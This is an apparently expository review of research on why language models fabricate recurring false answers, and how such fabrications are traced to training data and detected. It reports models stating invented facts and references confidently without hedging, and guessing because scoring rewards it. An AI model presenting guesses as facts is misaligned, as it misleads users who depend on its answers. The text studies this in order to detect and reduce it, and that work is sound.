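Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, looked for the particular words in a prompt that lead to a particular invention. They measure the association between an invention o and a set of words s as

Ψ = log [P(o | s) / P(o)].

Suppose a model names a particular paper in 1% of its answers overall, but in 40% of its answers to prompts that contain certain words, which need not be next to each other. The ratio is 40, so Ψ is ln 40, or about 3.7.

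Their software searched each prompt for the combination of tokens most strongly associated with the invention. The researchers kept that combination, up to half of the prompt, and replaced everything else with random tokens or with text from other language models. Given these altered prompts, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters repeated the invention 46.5% of the time, and Olmo 7B repeated it 42.5% of the time. When the researchers instead kept the words chosen by the best existing method, the rates were 19.8% and 27.5%.

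The comparison favours the new method because it searched for nearly the same property that the test measured. The averages also include tasks with few possible answers. On numerical questions, for example, the Llama model repeated its answer 86.8% of the time, and even the weakest of the other methods reached 54.4%. The results for invented software packages (47.5%) and scientific references (30.1%) are more informative, because the same name is unlikely to come up twice by chance.

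One of their examples resembles the fabricated references in published papers. When they gave GPT-4o a link to a preprint and asked for a summary, it described "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a famous 2014 paper that was not at that address. Their search traced the answer to fragments of the link, including the digits for the year and month. GPT-4o named the same paper when a similar link followed a sentence about a cat in an enchanted garden, and again when most of the prompt was random characters. The paper is real, but GPT-4o fabricated its connection to the link. They note that other well-known papers from the period can also appear.

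Olmo's training text is public, so Sun and colleagues could check whether it contained the same associations. They measured the share of documents with the trigger words that also contained the invented text, and found that it correlated at 0.72 with how often the model repeated the invention. This supports the idea that the inventions come from training data, but it does not show that removing those documents would stop the model from producing them.

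They also give a mathematical reason why frequent word combinations should dominate. How often a combination appears limits its influence on training, so a rare one has little effect even when the model's prediction for it is far off. Their proof covers a simplified attention mechanism, not a full language model.

### Can the shape of a sentence select the answer?

A frame contains grammar as well as words. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to associate a sequence of parts of speech with a subject area. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. For instance, a country always followed a phrase built like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with".

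The models completed 92–94% of the facts correctly when the sentence had the pattern from training. When the researchers put the same facts into a pattern that belonged to another type, accuracy fell to 40–51%. Changing the meaning had much less effect. Accuracy was still at least 90% when they kept the pattern but replaced the original words with antonyms, so that the sentence denied the connection.

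The wrong answers often fit the pattern. For Catalonia, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model answered "Spain" in the original pattern but "province" in a pattern it had learned for saying what kind of thing something is. For the French department of Tarn-et-Garonne, it answered "river" instead of "France".

The experiment was designed to make the pattern useful. All the sentences stated only that two things were connected, so their wording gave few clues about which fact to supply. Ordinary questions contain much better clues. "Province" is also a sensible way to finish a vague sentence about Catalonia.

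In Shaib and colleagues' best-known example, a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" This result is also less typical than it appears. When they replaced the words with random ones but kept the pattern, the fine-tuned models gave the correct answer at most 28% of the time.

They found similar drops in finished models. GPT-4o's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of tweets fell from 69% to 36% when the instructions were swapped for ones with the same meaning from a different part of a well-known training collection. They call this result speculative because they don't know whether OpenAI used that collection. They did not test reasoning models and have only preliminary results on fabrication.

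### Inventing as a fallback

When a model runs out of facts, it can repeat itself instead of inventing. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) studied when models do each. They asked 95 questions with short lists of correct answers but started each reply as a list of 25, such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings". The model then had to fill 20 more places after the five real colours.

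The models almost always gave correct items first, then invented ones, and finally repeated items they had already listed. Inventions made up a larger share of the replies, and repetitions a smaller share, in models with more parameters or more pretraining, and usually in models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

Prompts about the works of made-up people, such as the nonexistent manga artist Haru Tanemura, gave a similar result. Invented answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. None of the Pythia models abstained. Inventing a plausible title requires some knowledge of what manga titles look like, which could explain why weaker models repeated themselves instead.

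The demand for 25 items made fabrication likely, but when it was removed, larger Pythia models still repeated less and invented more than smaller ones. Telling models to list only facts they were sure of did not help, and nearly all of the instruction-tuned models invented more when told this. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B was a partial exception in the main test, because it often stopped early or changed the subject.

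Higher temperatures reduced repetition within a list but produced more inventions. Randomness may therefore make a default recur less often across runs without making the model more accurate. These models are old, and many were not trained to abstain, so the study mainly describes what pretraining produces.

### A lower bound from facts seen once

Pretraining causes some errors even when the training text contains none. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower bound on how often calibrated models fabricate as a result. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated language model produces pieces of information with probabilities that match, on average, how often they appear in real text.

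The proof concerns arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule could predict. If a fifth of the facts in a large sample of text appear only once, then about a fifth of the facts in the next sample will be new, according to the standard Good–Turing estimate. A calibrated model must therefore assign about a fifth of its probability to facts it has not seen. But it cannot distinguish these facts from the far more numerous falsehoods that look like them, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

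In its simplest form, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

fabrication rate ≥ M − C − 300F/H − 7/√n.

M is the share of facts that appear exactly once, and C measures how far the model is from being calibrated. F is the number of true facts, H is the number of possible falsehoods of the same kind, and n is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact.

Suppose M is 0.2, n is one million, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model (C = 0) would fabricate at least 19% of its statements of this kind. If C were 0.15, the bound would fall to about 4%.

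The result helps explain why models fabricate, but not why they repeat the same fabrications. It assumes that all unseen facts are about equally likely. A calibrated model would then spread its fabrications over a vast number of possibilities and rarely repeat one. A model that keeps giving the same false answer usually assigns it far more probability than a calibrated model would, so most recurring exact values are not the fabrications that the theorem predicts. The theorem also concerns unprompted text, although the paper discusses an extension to prompts.

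It does not make invented references inevitable either. Kalai and Vempala point out that most publications appear several times in training text, because other papers cite them and authors list them on their websites. They suggest that models may invent references for other reasons, such as limited capacity to store so many titles.

### Scoring that rewards a guess

Developers could teach models to abstain during the training that follows pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess can only help. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks scored this way, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. It adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, so training on their feedback can also discourage abstention.

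Right-or-wrong scoring can also encourage a model to repeat the same guess. In the journal example, a model that draws its answer from the true percentages is right 30% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²), while a model that always answers A is right 40% of the time. Pretraining favours matching the percentages, but the scoring favours always answering A, so training on such scores could turn a mild preference into a fixed default. This arithmetic does not show that it happened in any particular model. OpenAI did find that GPT-4 became less well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after reinforcement learning, which fits this explanation but also has other possible explanations.

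Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Abstention still earns zero. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is zero when p equals t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 90% likely to be right gains 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, that is, 0.6 points. Naming journal A, with its 40% chance, would cost an average of 1.4 points. Under ordinary scoring the same guess gains 0.4.

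In experiments by Kang and colleagues, changing the penalty for abstaining determined whether a model guessed, which shows that such rewards can affect guessing on a small scale. It is harder to show that benchmark scoring caused the habits of today's models, since developers also use many other training signals.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models rarely make clear when they are guessing. When a question left out what it referred to, the models either asked for clarification or chose something, usually without saying so. Only 27 of the 471 attempted answers to such questions stated the assumption or mentioned the missing context, and 52.0% of the 471 were wrong. Across all questions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

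### Internal signals for known and unknown names

A model can abstain only if something in its computation distinguishes the names it knows from those it doesn't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal using sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into simpler components. Some components became active for names the model could recall facts about, and others for names it did not recognise, such as those of some athletes or films.

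The researchers then changed these components artificially, which affected whether the chat version of the model refused to answer. They had found the components in the base model, so chat fine-tuning seems to have used a signal that already existed. The components also disrupted the attention that normally carries facts about a name to the place where the model produces its answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default. When a question mentions someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features that represent known entities suppress the refusal. The model declined to answer a question about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, but when the researchers activated the features for known answers, it replied quite consistently that Batkin played chess.

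Claude had no information about Batkin, so chess was a default answer. The experiment thus separates the mechanism that decides whether the model answers from whatever supplies the content. However, it covers only one made-up person and does not explain why the answer was chess.

Anthropic suggests that the same error can occur naturally when Claude recognises a name but has little other information about it. This could explain references that pair a real researcher with an invented title, because the familiar name suppresses the refusal and the model then generates a title to go with it. It might also explain why models define terms such as "levamisole dermatitis", in which both words are familiar. Nobody has tested either explanation on the models and prompts that produced those fabrications.

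### How often do current models guess?

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score runs from −100 to 100. It adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores abstentions, which is the penalty rule with a threshold of 0.5. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis reported scores of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5.

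The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20, its rate is 50%.

| Model | Hallucination rate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

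A low rate does not mean that a model knows more, since a model that never answered would have a rate of zero. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

The scores and rates imply that Opus answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly, while Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Opus would win if only correct answers counted. With one point deducted for each error, Carbon leads by 54 to 48. If the answers stayed the same but each error lost three points, Carbon would lead by about 45 to 13.

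Each model's rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, so the rates come from different sets of questions. This difference is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 59% to 4%. The test also doesn't record whether a model gives the same wrong answer twice.

### What is proved and what is conjecture?

The evidence supports some of the explanations above much better than others. In the table, "proved" means that the result follows mathematically from stated assumptions, which a real model may not meet.

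| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Without information about the particular case, matching the overall frequencies gives the lowest training error | Proved |
| A calibrated model must fabricate some arbitrary facts | Proved for unprompted text, under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions |
| Right-or-wrong scoring makes the most likely guess the best answer | Proved for a model that maximises its score |
| Models learn general frequencies before individual facts | Shown in small models trained on artificial biographies |
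| Common facts displace rare ones at a predictable rate | Shown in models with up to 13 billion parameters, with a few examples from larger ones |
| A few words can trigger the same invention in unrelated prompts | Shown in Olmo 7B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with an example from GPT-4o |
| A sentence pattern can change which answer a model gives | Shown in fine-tuned OLMo 2 models, uncertain for GPT-4o |
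| Signals for familiar names affect whether a model abstains | Shown by intervention in individual models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Benchmark scoring is a main reason why current models guess | Conjecture |
| These mechanisms produce the recurring diagnoses, package names and references of frontier models | Conjecture |

The last conjecture is plausible, because frontier models also learn by predicting text and give common answers in place of rare ones. But to test it properly, researchers would need access to the models' training data or internal activity, and outsiders rarely have either. Different mechanisms may also produce similar fabrications. GPT-5.4's sarcoidosis diagnoses could reflect the frequencies in medical text, a link between a few words in the prompt, or later training that rewarded a definite answer.

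### Is fabrication unavoidable?

In their paper, Kalai and Vempala reject the claim that language models will always fabricate, which people sometimes cite their theorem to prove. The bound includes the term C, so a developer can lower the minimum rate by making the model less calibrated, for example by training it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues likewise argue that fabrication is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. A program that answers from a fixed list of verified facts and otherwise replies "I don't know" never fabricates, although it is not very useful.

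Still, a model that gives every possible text some probability will occasionally produce a false one. The frequency is what matters in practice, and the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon indicates that developers have a good deal of control over it.

Abstaining prevents wrong answers but also some correct ones. Refusing to name journal A avoids a wrong answer 60% of the time and loses a correct one 40% of the time. A guess with those odds may be worth having for a programmer who will run the code anyway, but not for a diagnosis from a missing scan.

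A confidence threshold would also remove some fabrications more effectively than others. It works best on low-probability answers, which tend to change from run to run. A strong default such as "USD 1011 million" may be probable enough to pass. A model that guesses less often could therefore still produce its most repetitive fabrications.

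## How are templates found and traced to training data?

Anyone who can query a model can test whether a fabrication recurs. Tracing it to the training data also requires access to that data, which few developers publish.

### Four tests for recurrence

Suppose a model says that Chen first described the "Velmar correction", the invented method introduced earlier, in 1998. To check whether this is a default answer, a researcher can start by asking the same question 100 times, each in a new conversation and at an ordinary sampling temperature. If 94 replies name Chen, the true rate is probably between 87% and 97%. If no reply names Lee, the model could still name Lee up to about 3% of the time.

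Repetition shows how likely the model is to give an answer, but not why. The answer may be correct, so the researcher has to confirm that no such method exists. A temperature of zero, a fixed random seed or earlier answers left in the conversation can also cause repeats. Chen is also a common surname, so a model that made up a new statistician each time would still sometimes repeat it.

The next step is to change the wording. If the model still names Chen when asked "Who introduced the Velmar correction?", the answer does not depend on one exact phrasing. A harder test is to ask about a different invented method. Chen should appear again only if the name is a default for the frame, just as the same sums of money appeared in summaries of different companies in Li and Liu's study.

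A negative result applies only to the wordings the researcher tried. Claude defaulted very strongly to melanoma when the prompt said "mole", but not at all when it said "lesion". Prompts can also create a false positive. If every version mentions statistics in the late 1990s, the prompt already contains most of the date.

If the question came with a document or image, the researcher can remove it, then replace it with an unrelated one. An answer that stays the same in all three conditions does not depend on the document or image. Asadi and colleagues used the removal step to find that Gemini gave diagnoses for missing scans. Removing the scan alone cannot show that a model ignores a scan it does receive, because the model may use a default answer only when the scan is missing. The test also needs questions whose wording does not reveal the answer.

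Finally, the researcher can put the same questions to models from several developers and list the inventions they share. Shared inventions suggest a common cause but, as with the package names, do not show which one. For example, one model's output may have entered another's training data. The main false positives are correct answers that the checking method fails to recognise, like the real Python imports on Churilov's original list of names shared by five models.

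### Repeated patterns of grammar

These tests work best for names and numbers. A frame is harder to find by comparing text, because its words can change from one reply to the next. Before their sentence-pattern experiments, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues replaced every word with its part of speech, so that sentences with the same structure looked identical even if they shared no vocabulary (*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, 2024).

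The method has three steps:

1. A program labels each word in a collection of texts with a tag from the Penn Treebank, a standard scheme with 36 tags for English.
2. It counts every sequence of tags of a chosen length, from four to eight, and keeps the 100 most common. These are the syntactic templates.
3. The researchers look for the same sequences in the model's training corpus.

For example, the tags for "The film is a poignant and beautiful portrait" are:

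| Word | Tag | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The | DT | Determiner |
| film | NN | Singular noun |
| is | VBZ | Verb, third person singular present |
| a | DT | Determiner |
| poignant | JJ | Adjective |
| and | CC | Coordinating conjunction |
| beautiful | JJ | Adjective |
| portrait | NN | Singular noun |

The sequence of the last six tags, from "is" to "portrait", appeared 103 times in 500 film summaries by OLMo 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The phrase "has a stable and profitable business" has the same six tags, and may be true of one company and false of another. Syntactic templates are patterns of form, so finding one doesn't show whether the sentence is true.

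On average, 95% of the models' film summaries contained at least one six-tag template, compared with 38% of the human-written texts. Changing the temperature hardly affected OLMo's rate. But longer texts are more likely to contain a template, and after adjusting for length, OLMo's film summaries had almost the same template density as human summaries (0.041 versus 0.040 per word). In reviews of medical evidence, 83% of human-written texts contained a template, and only two of the nine models used templates more densely than people did. Because people's technical writing is also formulaic, we can learn little about a model from a repeated sentence structure in its technical writing.

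To find where OLMo's templates came from, Shaib and colleagues tagged a random 10 billion tokens of Dolma, its pretraining corpus, and listed the 50,000 most common six-tag sequences. The list included about 75% of OLMo's templates, compared with 34% of randomly chosen non-template sequences. OLMo also learned the templates early. At the first saved stage of training, after 4 billion tokens, text that matched them had a perplexity of about 200, compared with about 500 for other text. Fine-tuning therefore did not introduce most of them.

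The definition of a template partly explains the gap between 75% and 34%. Templates are the most common sequences in the model's output, and sequences common in one large collection of English are likely to be common in another. A better comparison would use the most common sequences in similar human-written texts, which would show how much of the overlap comes from ordinary grammar. The remaining 25% may also occur in Dolma, either outside the sample or too rarely to make the list.

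In another experiment, which comes closer to fabrication, they gave OLMo the first 50 tokens of passages that recur in Dolma and compared its continuations with the originals. The continuation matched the original's text in 5.3% of cases and its tags in 6.4%. The difference is due to passages where OLMo kept the structure but changed some of the words or numbers.

One such training passage gave the average asking rent for industrial space in a place called Peterson as $5.94 per square foot a year, and the rate for Class B buildings as $5.63. OLMo reproduced the sentences almost word for word, but changed Class B to Class A and gave both figures as $13.92. A researcher would have to search the training data for $13.92 to find out whether it came from another page.

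### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading a whole corpus for every search would take far too long. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), an essay by the lead developer of the search engine Infini-gram, points out that publishing a dozen-terabyte dataset does not by itself let people find out what it contains. Larger models tend to finish a proverb with its usual last word even when told to write something else, and Infini-gram began when the developer wanted to know whether this depended on how often the proverb appeared in training.

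Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, made such counts fast with a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text, and the array lists all the suffixes in alphabetical order. For the text "the cat saw the dog", the list is:

1. cat saw the dog
2. dog
3. saw the dog
4. the cat saw the dog
5. the dog

The suffixes that begin with "the" are next to each other, at positions 4 and 5, so the word occurs twice. To count a phrase, the program only has to find the first and last matching entries, which it does by repeatedly halving the list. For 1.4 trillion tokens, finding each entry takes about 40 comparisons, and a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the phrase is.

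The index for a corpus of that size takes up about 10 terabytes. Liu and colleagues built indexes for four public corpora, including Dolma, totaling about 5 trillion tokens. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of index that is only 44% as large as the text.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool on Infini-gram that compares a model's whole reply with its training data. For one of the OLMo 2 models, this means 4.6 trillion tokens, including the fine-tuning examples. The tool works as follows:

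1. It finds the longest passages in the reply that appear word for word in the training data, without crossing from one sentence into the next.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keeps the passages with the lowest products, which are usually long or contain rare words. It keeps one passage for every 20 tokens of the reply, so 23 for a reply of 458 tokens.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
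4. It merges overlapping passages and excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the prompt and reply.

The first three steps take about 4.5 seconds on average. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document is not evidence that the reply is true or proof that the document caused the reply.

Even so, OLMoTrace has helped explain one false default answer. According to Ai2's *Going beyond open data*, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the false date in fine-tuning examples, and the developers removed such statements from the data for the 32-billion-parameter model. The date, the claim and the first-person wording all match, which is strong evidence that the answer came from those examples. Ai2 would have to train the same model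 with and without them to establish the cause, and it reports no such comparison.

OLMoTrace was less useful when the programmer Simon Willison asked a later model, Olmo 3 32B Think, for a short biography of himself. Willison (2025) recounts in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* that the model wrongly said he had co-founded a company called "co:here" and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched part of the template, "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", to somebody else's biography, but it found no source for the false claims.

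The false claim may not appear in any training document. Willison writes about AI companies, including Anthropic, so the training data probably contains pages that mention both him and Anthropic without describing him as an employee. A model could combine the two names into a false claim that he works there. Infini-gram can find documents that contain several given phrases, but someone would still have to read them and judge whether they could have led to the error.

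Exact search also fails when a model copies a structure but changes the names in it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. The tool beat a rival method on seven-token excerpts, but on excerpts longer than 15 tokens it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points lower on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name breaks a long match into short ones that many unrelated documents share. A fabrication template filled in with different details would cause the same problem.

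Exact search is therefore most useful for recurring exact values, and finding no match can be more informative than finding one. If a complete training corpus does not contain "USD 1011 million" in any format, the model cannot have copied it, whereas a match would show only that it could have.

All of this requires the complete training data. The developers of Llama and Mistral publish their models' weights, which let people download and run the models, but not the pretraining text. Willison mentions only two comparable projects that also publish their data, Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus. A search of Dolma could show that a phrase from GPT-5.4's diagnoses or Gemini's package names was common on the web, but not how often the model had seen it.

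### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Researchers have nevertheless tried to trace one invented term, "vegetative electron microscopy", in commercial models. No such technique exists, though scanning electron microscopy is a standard laboratory technique. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a published paper in 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, then found it in several more, mostly by groups that included authors from Iran.

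Magazinov suspected that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a badly digitised 1959 article. It was printed in two columns, with "vegetative" on the left directly opposite "electron microscopy" on the right. Software that read straight across the page would have joined them, and a language model could then have learned the joined phrase.

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, tested this idea. They found two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews* with such scanning errors and had several models continue snippets of the original text. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. For GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all gave the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative.

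The researchers then compared what they knew about the models' training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source. They could not search the data itself, so this is an inference. GPT-3 is also about 100 times as large as GPT-2, so it might have memorised a rare phrase that GPT-2 would not have, even with the same training data.

Freethink's *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* describes the team as having "seemingly proven" Magazinov's theory, but the test does not show that models put the phrase into the later papers, which is also part of the theory. A model that can complete a snippet from a 1950s paper might never use the phrase when someone asks it to describe how they photographed a sample. Repeating that ordinary request many times would better test whether a model uses the phrase by default.

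The phrase has a second likely origin, a mistranslation from Farsi, in which the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Snoswell and colleagues found the phrase in the English captions and abstracts of Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it. In any of the later papers, it could have come from a language model, a mistranslation or an earlier paper.

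Some publishers made the phrase harder to recognise as an error. According to Retraction Watch, Elsevier initially defended its use in a paper about bacterial cellulose, saying it was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction. News stories about the mistake also contain the phrase, so a search of a newer corpus would find many copies unrelated to the original scans. Filtering out every mention would also remove the explanations of why the phrase is wrong.

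### Detecting fabricated tables

A journal editor who suspects that a model invented a paper's results usually has only the paper to examine. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) look for evidence in the suspect paper's tables. They distinguish a table's skeleton (its title, headings and row labels) from its numbers. A model can easily imitate the skeleton because many papers use the same tests and measures, but realistic experimental results should be harder to invent.

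To compare the two parts, a separate language model scores each table once with the numbers hidden and once with only the digits. Let z be the perplexity of the digits minus the perplexity of the skeleton. The mismatch is then

f = sign(z) × ln(1 + |z|),

where sign(z) is 1 if z is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the digits have a perplexity of 12 and the skeleton 5, z is 7 and f is ln 8, or about 2.1. A high value means that the numbers are unusual compared with the skeleton around them.

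The full system also measures each table's shape and looks for regularities in the numbers. Fabricated tables repeat values more often, contain more columns that steadily rise or fall, and use fewer decimal places. The system takes the median of each measure across a paper's tables and passes these medians to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

Huang and colleagues built and tested the system with 1,012 recent human-written papers on language processing and 976 papers that GPT-4o fabricated when given the abstracts of real ones. They then tested it on 197 papers fabricated by the newer GPT-5.2 and 203 more human-written papers. In the table, AUROC is the probability that the system gives a random fabricated paper a higher score than a random human-written one, so guessing would score 0.5.

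| | GPT-4o test | GPT-5.2 test |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.987 | 0.883 |
| Fabricated papers flagged | 93.3% | 21.8% |
| Human papers wrongly flagged | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Three doctoral students who judged 50 tables by eye scored only 0.66, so the system still ranked GPT-5.2's papers better than the students ranked tables from the original generator. But at a threshold meant to limit false accusations to about 5%, the system missed almost four fifths of GPT-5.2's papers.

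The mismatch contributes less to detection than the paper's emphasis suggests. On GPT-4o's papers, it had an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.79 on its own, depending on which model did the scoring, while the shape of the tables alone reached 0.963. GPT-4o wrote its papers from a fixed document template, so the system may have partly learned to recognise that template's layout. If GPT-5.2 lays out its tables differently, that would help explain why the system missed so many of its papers.

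False alarms would also be a problem, because most papers are probably genuine. Suppose GPT-5.2 had fabricated 100 of 10,000 submissions. At the rates in the second test, the system would flag about 22 of the fabricated papers and 535 of the genuine ones. A paper with one invented table among several real ones could go undetected, because the median gives little weight to a single unusual table. Huang and colleagues recommend using the system only to choose which papers to examine by hand, not as proof of misconduct.

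## Which checks miss recurring fabrications, and which catch them?

Several automatic checks ask a model the same question more than once and compare the answers, which a journal editor with only the finished paper cannot do. These checks are based on the assumption that a model's answers stay the same when it has learned the information and vary when it makes something up, so they tend to miss fabrications that recur.

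### Comparing a model's answers with each other

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) describes a check that needs no outside database. It compares a model's answer with 20 more answers to the same prompt, sampled at a temperature of 1. In one version, a language model judges whether each of the 20 supports a given sentence in the original answer. A yes counts as 0 and a no as 1, and the sentence's score is the average. A score near 1 suggests that the sentence is fabricated.

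The reasoning is that training text mentions Lionel Messi often, so a model gives "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a". After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many occupations, so repeated answers differ. On 238 Wikipedia-style articles by GPT-3, the check found false sentences better than methods that use the model's token probabilities. People had marked 73% of the sentences in these articles as at least partly wrong.

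The semantic entropy method of Farquhar and colleagues puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The entropy of the groups is

SE = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c),

where P(c) is the probability of group c. If the model's probabilities are not available, the share of sampled answers in each group can take their place.

Llama 2 gave four different functions for a protein called STARD10, including regulating cell division and breaking down fats. If four such answers were equally likely, their entropy would be 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. Claude's replies about the missing picture of an older white man's mole were 94% melanoma and 6% refusals, so their entropy is 0.94 × 0.089 + 0.06 × 4.059, or about 0.33 bits.

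In practice, the diagnosis would often look even less suspicious than that small figure suggests. With ten samples, there is a 54% chance (0.94¹⁰) that all ten would name melanoma, and the measured entropy would then be zero, the same as for ten correct answers about the capital of France. SelfCheckGPT would give the diagnosis a score of about 0.06, which marks it as probably true.

Semantic entropy is still useful for detecting errors that vary from one answer to the next. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, it had an AUROC of 0.79 for telling wrong answers from right ones, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored meaning. It can raise false alarms, for example when a model gives a date sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998. A more important limit, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically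 bad".

### Errors that never vary

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how serious this limit is. They took a model's most likely answer to each question and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong in the same way. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 for detecting errors that varied, but only 0.36–0.54 for self-consistent ones. Guessing would score 0.5.

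Much of this result follows from the definition. A self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero, so a correct answer can hardly score lower, and one that varies slightly looks more likely to be wrong. The finding about model size is more informative. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong.

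Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, examined why a model's repeated answers agree when they are wrong. They estimated how often GPT-4.1 gave each wrong answer to each question, then simulated independent votes with those preferences. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities on multiple-choice science questions, 59–78% on competition mathematics, and essentially all of it for five open-weight models. Most wrong majorities thus reflected a stable preference for one wrong answer, which is how a default filling behaves. The researchers conclude that agreement is graded evidence for an answer and does not guarantee that it is correct.

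Rewording the question exposes some of these errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls a wrong answer a "semantic illusion" when the model can answer the same question, or an equivalent one, correctly. According to *HACK* (2025), models can give wrong answers with high certainty even when they have the right knowledge. Varying the wording could have caught Claude's melanoma diagnoses, which depended on the word "mole", but not GPT-5.4's diagnoses of seborrhoeic keratosis.

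### Asking another model

Using a second model as a check helps only if it makes different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second collection with 349 models and usually more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

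Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A strong checker may therefore share more errors with the strong model it is checking than a weak checker would. A model acting as judge also overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct.

Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%.

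*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports better results from using several models from different companies. Each model solved the problem, and their most common answer decided which of 12 solutions by one model to accept. On 30 problems from a mathematics competition, this method selected a correct solution 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for a majority vote among the 12 solutions. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was only 2.6 percentage points, which could be chance.

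Liu also gives a formula for the errors that no such panel can detect, which are those where all M models give the same wrong answer:

undetectable errors = P(all M models are wrong) × sᴹ.

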